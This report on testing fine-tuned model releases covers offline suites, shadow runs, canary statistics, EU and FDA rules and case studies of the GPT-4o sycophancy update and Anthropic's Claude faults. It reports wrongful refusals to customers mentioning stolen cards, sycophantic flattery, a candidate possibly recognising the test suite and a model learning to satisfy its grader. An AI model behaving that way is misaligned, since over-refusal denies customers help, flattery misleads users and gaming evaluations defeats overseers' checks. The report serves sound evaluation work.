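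A weighted score avoids rejecting a good candidate over one small loss, but it can hide a serious loss. For example, a candidate that is much better at billing disputes but much worse at refusing harmful requests could still get a good overall score.

| | Weight | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing disputes handled acceptably | 0.5 | 40% | 50% |
| General accuracy | 0.3 | 80% | 78.5% |
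| Harmful requests refused | 0.2 | 98% | 80% |
| Weighted score | | 63.6 | 64.6 |

The candidate wins, although it helps with ten times as many harmful requests.

The company could instead have people review a structured report that lists every difference with its uncertainty, the items lost and the worst replies. Reviewers can notice patterns that no formula covers, such as most of the lost items concerning the same cancellation deadline. But a launch date or one vivid example can sway them, and two groups might reach opposite decisions from the same report.

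Combining blocking limits, a weighted score and human review is probably safest. The limits apply automatically, the score ranks only the candidates that meet them, and reviewers can stop a release but can't waive a blocking limit. If reviewers accept a loss beyond the margin, they write down why before the canary starts.

### When offline and shadow results disagree

Some disagreements between offline tests and shadow runs are only apparent. A gain of one point in one and a loss of one point in the other may both be noise. The two also cover different requests. If the candidate helps with account theft in the offline tests but the shadow run shows no such failure, the offline failure still counts, because users may not have asked for that kind of help during the shadow run.

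Suppose instead that a candidate gains three points on the test suite and loses 1.5 in the shadow run, and that both differences are too large to be chance. The company can find the cause by running the suite's items through the shadow pipeline and the real requests through the offline software, using both model versions and the same grader each time.

| Candidate's score minus the incumbent's, in points | Offline software | Shadow pipeline |
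|---|---|---|
| Test-suite items | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Real requests | −1.2 | −1.5 |

Here the result depends on the requests and barely on the software, so **unrepresentative tests** are the likely cause. The shadow result better predicts what ordinary customers will experience, and the company should identify the kinds of request missing from the suite. If the candidate looks safer on the suite than on real requests, it may also have recognised the suite as a test.

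If both rows had shown +3.0 offline and −1.5 in the shadow pipeline, the cause would be a **pipeline mismatch**. The shadow software might be cutting off long conversations, or the offline software might be leaving out the tools. The company should compare each setup with the live service, fix the one that differs and rerun it before using its result.

**Grader error** can produce the same pattern as unrepresentative tests, because a grader that is accurate on tidy test items may misjudge messy real conversations. To check for this, people grade a few hundred replies from each row without knowing which version wrote them. If the disagreement disappears in their grades, the grader caused it.

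GitHub's engineers sort individual errors by whether the model, prompt, input, pipeline, dataset or label was at fault. Each cause needs a different repair. If the label was wrong, retraining the model to fix the error would make the model worse.

Until the company knows why the two results differ, it should act on the worse one for anything on the blocking list and delay the decision for other measures. Averaging the results would mix a sound measurement with a faulty one.

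### The decision on the support assistant

The company trained its actual candidate to handle billing disputes better. On 400 disputes kept out of training, acceptable replies rose from 160 to 200. On the 1,000-item suite, which measures general accuracy on other support questions, acceptable replies fell from 800 to 785. The measured loss is 1.5 points, but the true loss could be as large as 2.9, so the candidate fails to meet the 2-point margin. In the shadow run, refusals rose from 4% to 6% of replies and bad replies from 3.0% to 4.5%. The candidate broke none of the blocking limits.

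Counting outcomes alone favours release. If 15,000 of the 50,000 daily conversations are disputes, a ten-point gain means 1,500 more good outcomes a day. A 1.5-point loss on the other 35,000 means 525 fewer, and even a 2.9-point loss means about 1,000 fewer. But the company set the margin to protect customers with ordinary questions, and dropping it now would mean choosing the margin after seeing the scores. If the margin was a mistake, the company can change it for the next candidate.

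| Result | Doubt | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes up 10 points | The grader may just prefer the new style | People grade 200 pairs of dispute replies blind, with the billing records in front of them |
| General accuracy down 1.5 points | The true loss could be almost nothing or nearly 3 points | People read the 75 items that flipped, then the company runs 2,000 new items |
| Refusals up from 4% to 6% | The new refusals may be correct | People read 200 requests that only the candidate refused |

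With 2,000 new items and the same share of flips, the allowance for chance is about one point, so the candidate passes if its net loss is 19 items or fewer. A candidate with no true loss would pass about 95% of the time, and one that is truly 1.5 points worse would pass about 20% of the time. Retesting makes a bad candidate more likely to pass. A candidate whose true loss equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing a single test and a nearly 10% chance of passing at least one of two, so the company should decide beforehand how many retests it allows.

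In 10,000 shadow replies, the candidate refused 200 more requests than the incumbent and gave 150 more bad replies. The extra refusals are the most urgent to check because they may also explain the bad replies. If all 150 extra bad replies were refusals of harmless requests, the company has only one fault to fix.

Suppose the reviewers find that about 1.5% of the fine-tuned model's replies are wrongful refusals, mostly to customers who mention stolen cards. At 200,000 replies a day, full release would mean about 3,000 wrongful refusals daily.

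Retraining is the obvious remedy, but the company should first test its saved checkpoints, since an earlier one may have most of the gain and less of the damage. If none does, it can retrain with a lower learning rate.

**Mixing in old data** means adding examples of what the incumbent already does well, here account questions and harmless requests that mention theft. The incumbent's own good replies are probably safer examples than human agents' messages, because models seem to lose less of their existing ability when they train on text like their own. This may not fully repair the regression. When Qi and colleagues added safety examples to ordinary training data, they undid only part of the damage. The retrained model is a new candidate, so it needs to go through the whole test suite again.

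**Restricting use** means sending only billing disputes to the candidate and everything else to the incumbent. This could keep most of the 1,500 extra good outcomes without the loss elsewhere. But some conversations change subject halfway. Disputes also often involve stolen cards, so the company first has to check refusals on disputes separately.

A paired offline test is a better way to resolve the doubt about accuracy than a canary release, which gives the new version to a few users. The offline test needs about 2,600 items to detect a fall from 80% to 78.5%, and it exposes nobody to a fault the company already knows about. A canary release needs about 5,700 graded canary conversations to detect the same fall, because the two versions answer different customers.

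The best choice here is to keep the incumbent and retrain with the mixed data. Restricted use is a reasonable stopgap if disputes are expensive for the company and the candidate doesn't refuse more of them than the incumbent does.

### What the canary adds

If the retrained candidate passes, the company sends it 1% of conversations, or 500 a day. The company randomly assigns each customer to a version, and a customer who comes back the next day gets the same one.

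At this stage, the company can see for the first time how customers react to the candidate and how it uses tools for real. These signals still need interpretation. Fewer requests for a human could mean the candidate solves more problems, or that it makes human agents harder to reach.

The company writes down in advance what will trigger a rollback.

| Signal | Trigger | Earliest useful reading |
|---|---|---|
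| A failure on the blocking list | One confirmed case | As soon as somebody reports it |
| Failed tool calls | More than 10 in the last 100 conversations | About five hours |
| Complaints | The repeated-looks test described below | Days |
| Customers returning with the same problem | A preset rise over the incumbent's rate | More than a week |

A program can switch traffic back to the previous model, as *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* recommends for its canary, which takes about 10% of traffic. Switching back doesn't correct the answers people have already received from the candidate. The company should keep a list of the candidate's conversations so that staff can contact anyone whose answer promised a refund that the policy doesn't allow.

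### How long the canary has to run

Suppose 1.0% of the incumbent's conversations lead to a complaint and the company wants to detect a rise to 1.5%. The incumbent still handles 49,500 conversations a day, so the company knows its rate almost exactly and only the canary's rate is uncertain. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of canary conversations is:

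n = [1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))]² / (q − p)²

Here p is the incumbent's complaint rate and q is the higher rate the company wants to detect.

| Complaint rate to detect | Canary conversations | Time at 1% of traffic | Time at 5% of traffic | Extra complaints by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 980 | 2 days | Half a day | 10 |
| 1.5% | 3,500 | 7 days | 1.4 days | 18 |
| 1.2% | 20,500 | 41 days | 8 days | 41 |

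It makes sense to start with a small canary and widen it once complaints have had time to come in. The number of extra complaints doesn't depend on the size of the canary, but a larger one handles more conversations before the first complaints arrive. If customers typically complain three days after a conversation, a 5% canary will have handled 7,500 conversations before the first day's problems show up in complaints, compared with 1,500 for a 1% canary.

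### Checking every day without false alarms

The company will want to look at the complaints every day, but an ordinary significance test is designed for a single look. If the two versions were equally good and the company ran a test at the 5% level after each of seven days, it would roll back the candidate about 17% of the time.

A group sequential test solves this with a stricter threshold at each look. For seven equally spaced looks, requiring a p-value below 0.013 each time keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5%. The company has to fix the number of looks in advance.

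An anytime-valid test needs no schedule. It works like the betting test that Richter and colleagues used for toxicity. The company starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the candidate's complaint rate is 1.5% and not 1.0%. After each conversation it multiplies the stake:

- after a complaint, by 1.5 / 1.0 = 1.5
- after no complaint, by 98.5 / 99.0, or about 0.995

If the true complaint rate is 1.0%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 1.5 + 0.99 × (98.5 / 99.0) = 1, so the bet is fair. As in the toxicity test, rolling back when the stake reaches 20 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. Fourteen complaints in the first 500 conversations would trigger a rollback, as would 51 in the first 3,500.

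If the true rate is 1.5%, the alarm comes after about 2,900 conversations on average, or six days. The timing varies a lot, and roughly one time in four the test would raise no alarm within the week. These are modest drawbacks for a test that allows an early stop when the candidate is much worse.

A delivery strike during the canary would raise complaints about both versions and could trigger the alarm. To avoid a false alarm, the company can bet on which version each complaint comes from. If the versions are equally good, 1% of complaints should come from the canary, and if the candidate's complaint rate is 50% higher, about 1.49% should. The company therefore multiplies the stake by 1.49 for each canary complaint and by 0.995 for each of the others. The bet stays fair during a strike because complaints rise for both versions.

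A week without obvious problems doesn't prove that the candidate is harmless, so the company needs an upper limit on the complaint rate here too. With 38 complaints in 3,500 conversations, the observed rate is 1.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.4%. If the company can accept that, it might widen the canary to 5% of traffic and then 25%. It will also find rare faults in these later stages. Collecting the 30,000 conversations needed to detect a one-in-10,000 fault takes 60 days at 1% of traffic, 12 days at 5% and less than three at 25%.

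### What the law asks of those who modify models

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risks that the most capable models pose). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

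The support company is far below the threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, and fine-tuning hardly changes the number of parameters. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the company makes three passes over 100 million tokens of chats, fine-tuning takes about 1/50,000 of the original compute. Even if the company exceeded the threshold, its duties would cover only the modification and the new data.

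The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines aren't legally binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. The FAQ presents the one-third threshold almost as a firm rule, while the guidelines call it indicative. The difference could matter, because compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* warns that some modifications substantially change a model's behaviour and risks with little compute. Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, for example, took only 6,000 training examples.

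Stricter rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A "substantial modification" to one of these systems can require a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) concludes that an update probably doesn't count as substantial if the provider declared it in advance in a change control plan. CERRE is a think tank, and the paper is part of a series with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

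CERRE also gives an example of what such a plan can miss. A hospital system that scores patients' surgical risk gets an update within its plan and becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Two other systems use the score, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and one to warn when patients deteriorate. Both may now receive scores unlike those they were tested on, so the warning system could get worse although nobody has changed it. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which the National Law Review says will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

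In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a medical device together with a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test each one, sets the results each must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. The maker can then release changes that follow the plan without a new application. A plan for software that reads X-rays might cover retraining on images from a new scanner. Using the software to detect a different disease would normally need a new application, however well the retrained model performed.

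## Regressions that passed the checks

A company can run offline tests, consult experts, release in stages and still give its users a worse product. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts of how this happened. In OpenAI's April 2025 case, training had changed the model's weights. In Anthropic's two cases, in 2025 and 2026, the weights were unchanged, and the faults were in the servers, settings and software around them.

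### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to replace GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with a newly trained version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem only to too much attention to short-term feedback. The later explanation is more useful to other developers because it implies that testing each change separately isn't enough.

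The new version's offline results generally looked good, and people in A/B tests liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), citing four employees, report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that people were also more likely to return to it daily. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the model.

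The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. In that case, the company's decision process failed as well as its tests.

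Users complained almost immediately. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More seriously, OpenAI found that the model was also fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. On Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had been in service for about five days.

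According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering, but OpenAI kept it to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding. The incumbent had therefore already regressed, and a comparison with it could have shown only the latest part of the decline. This is why a team should also compare each candidate with a fixed older version.

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavioural problems could now block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase. It used sycophancy scores as a reward when training GPT-5. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the offline sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying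 users. The offline and live results agree well, although both could be too favourable if GPT-5 had learned to satisfy the grader that scored it in training.

Some users thought GPT-5 was the regression. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many people complained about losing GPT-4o's personality, and that OpenAI brought the old model back for paying users. Developers therefore can't use user ratings to determine how agreeable a model should be. They have to decide that first and then measure whether the candidate has moved away from it.

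OpenAI hasn't published an experiment on which other checks would have caught the update, so we can only infer the answer. An offline sycophancy test probably would have, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Adler asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what such a test would have shown, which depends partly on the grader. In *FIGS* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna answered 400 questions and then replied to users who disputed its answers. With the strongest kind of objection, GPT-4o graded 93 items as sycophantic and Gemini 3.8 Flash graded 40, based on the same replies. The two graders agreed on only 29 sycophantic items. Neither count is a reliable measure of the sycophancy rate, but a team that used the same unchanged grader on both the incumbent and the candidate could still have noticed a large increase.

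Some sycophancy tests don't need a model grader. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, described the same personal conflict to a chatbot from each side and counted how often it told both people they weren't at fault. The support company could ask its model about the refund deadline twice, once as a customer who is sure it is 60 days and once as one who is sure it is 14. A model that agrees with both is sycophantic, whatever the real deadline is.

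Blind pairwise preference would probably have favoured the faulty version, as the A/B test did. A replay with fixed graders would have caught the fault only if it had included a grader for sycophancy, and even the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked in 2026 didn't include sycophancy. The closest categories were encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusional beliefs. For GPT-5.4, replay underestimated the first by about two thirds and the second by 40%.

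Open-ended review of paired replies had a better chance of catching the flattery, because it was obvious in ordinary conversations. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had language models look for faults in real ChatGPT conversations without telling them what to expect. The models recovered known differences in tone between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. However, the audit started from conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and a flattered user may seem happy. Sheahan also concluded that o1, released months before the GPT-4o update, wasn't capable enough for this kind of audit, so expert testers may have been the best detector OpenAI had in April 2025.

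### Anthropic's serving faults, August–September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models.

| Fault | What went wrong | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some short requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for conversations of up to a million tokens | August 5 to September 16, and longer on Amazon's platform |
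| Corrupted output | A wrong setting sometimes gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context | August 25 to September 2 |
| Faulty token selection | A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration | Late August to September 12 |

The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of them. A user's follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some people had a whole bad conversation while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. This share is much larger than the share of requests because each person sends many messages. Even at a steady 0.8%, someone who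 sent 45 independently routed messages would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

The corrupted output was easier to recognise. Users who asked a question in English sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The token-selection fault went back further, to December 2024, when engineers found that one type of server occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. That bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

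Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases. These missed the faults partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The support company's 1,000-item test suite would have had the same problem. If the company's servers misrouted 0.8% of the items and every misrouted reply failed, the expected score would fall only from 80% to 79.4%, about half a standard error. The actual loss would be smaller, since many misrouted replies would be acceptable.

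Users first complained in early August, but the company couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By late August they were frequent enough that it started investigating. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, engineers didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's routing change. Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The support company could reduce this problem, without weakening privacy for everyone, by letting dissatisfied customers share their conversations.

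Six weeks passed between the first misrouted request and the fix on most platforms. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters before deployment and replaced the faulty selection method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

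Testing the model alone or in a shadow run on separate servers would probably have missed all three faults. This inference is fairly safe because neither method would have used the faulty parts of the live service. Direct checks on live replies would probably have caught the corrupted output, because a program can easily count Thai characters in answers to English questions. To check for the routing error, a program could have compared the length of each request with the type of server that handled it, without judging the quality of the reply.

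The faulty token selection is harder to detect. The most promising method is probably a distribution test like that of Gao and colleagues, which would send the same prompts many times to the live service and to a trusted reference copy. The test would have to run at the batch sizes of real traffic. Tracking the model's token probabilities might not be enough, because the bug affected how the servers chose among tokens after calculating those probabilities.

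### Anthropic's changes to Claude Code, March–April 2026

The next year, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that led to another wave of complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates.

| Change | Reason for it | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Long waits made the program seem frozen | March 4 to April 7 |
| Deleting old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Resuming them would be faster and cheaper | March 26 to April 10 (with the bug) |
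| A length limit in the system prompt | The new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy | April 16 to April 20 |

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history, which gives the model a record of why it made each edit. The system was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after a long break. Because of a bug, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block, so the model continued working with less and less of that record. The length limit was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task required more detail.

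The three changes got past the checks in different ways. Internal tests of the lower effort setting showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Anthropic decided the trade was worthwhile, but users disagreed. That was a poor choice of margin, which better measurement alone wouldn't have prevented. The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. The length limit went through several weeks of internal testing, and the evaluations Anthropic ran showed no regression.

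Users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Some also reached their usage limits sooner, probably because the deletions forced the system to reprocess text it could otherwise have reused from a cache. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She counted Claude's actions, a method that needs no reference answers, and found that it had moved from researching a problem first to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms fit the causes it found.

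The problems lasted almost seven weeks. Anthropic began investigating in early March but couldn't at first reproduce what users described, and took more than a week to find the cause of the deletion bug. The length limit lasted only four days, because engineers were already running a broader set of tests and removing lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect. Scores on one evaluation fell 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

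A drop of that size isn't especially hard to measure. On the support company's 1,000 items, 52 losses and 22 gains would be a three-point drop with a p-value below 0.001. The original evaluations therefore probably missed the drop because they covered the wrong tasks, and more items of the same kind might not have helped. The 3% comes from one of several evaluations, so chance may have exaggerated it, but removing a line from a prompt is easy enough that Anthropic was right not to wait for certainty.

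Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised to have more of its staff use the same version as customers, and to give changes that might reduce intelligence longer trials and gradual rollouts. Afterward, it had two models review the code change that contained the deletion bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 didn't. The result is encouraging, but the test covered a single bug that engineers already knew about.

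We can again only infer what else would have caught the first two problems. A strict enough margin, fixed in advance, might have stopped the lower effort setting. A randomised canary could have shown whether users got worse results, but their choice of setting would have been misleading, because most kept the new default even though many were unhappy.

Replay would probably have missed the deletion bug, because it gives the model the logged history intact and the fault was in how the product rebuilt that history. Simulated conversations could have caught it only if one included a break of more than an hour. The best chance of catching it would have been a canary on the version customers used, with separate results for resumed sessions and a check on the cost of each request. That cost should have risen as soon as the deletions began. A broader offline suite did catch the regression caused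 by the length limit.

### Users meet the whole system

Only the GPT-4o update changed the model's weights, but Anthropic's faults are just as relevant to a team that fine-tunes. The support company's customers use its model together with a system prompt, servers, tools and stored history, and a fault in any of these can ruin a reply.

Klem and Peters show that a model's behavior can depend heavily on the product around it. They sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through the consumer websites and the developer interfaces. The websites generally gave more sycophantic answers, with the odds up to 7.6 times as high. But on the test with two sides of a conflict, DeepSeek was much more sycophantic through the developer interface, where it told both people they weren't at fault in 82% of cases, compared with 43% on the website. The study can't show which part of each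 product caused the difference. Because the direction varies, a team has to test the product itself rather than test the bare model and apply a standard correction. In the Claude Code case, tests through the developer interface would have shown nothing wrong, because none of the three changes affected it.

A team can also blame a fine-tune for a problem it didn't cause. Anthropic introduced the length limit in its prompt on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a user who noticed worse code could reasonably have blamed the new model. Testing the limit on Opus 4.6 as well showed that it lowered both models' results.

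The opposite mistake is to miss a serving fault because the fine-tuned model is better. This could happen if the support company released a better candidate in the same week as new serving software that cut off some replies.

| Acceptable replies | Old serving software | New serving software |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 80% | 77% |
| Candidate | 83% | 80% |

The company sees a score of 80% both before and after the release, so it may conclude that the fine-tuning achieved nothing and not notice that customers are missing a three-point improvement. If the candidate had been no better than the incumbent, the score would have fallen to 77%, and the company might have spent weeks retraining a model that had no fault. Running both versions on both sets of software separates the effect of the model from the effect of the software.

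The companies seem to have reacted faster when a fault reached more people and affected them more consistently. The GPT-4o update changed the default model for everyone, and OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the rollout. The routing error affected fewer than one request in 100 for more than three weeks, and the deletion bug affected only sessions that somebody had left for an hour. Companies chose to disclose these few faults, so they aren't evidence of how often checks fail. But in all three cases users noticed something wrong before the company understood it, and Anthropic had no clear way to connect their complaints with its recent changes. The support company can prepare for this with little effort by keeping one dated list of every change to the model, prompt, servers and tools, and recording with each complaint which versions produced the reply.
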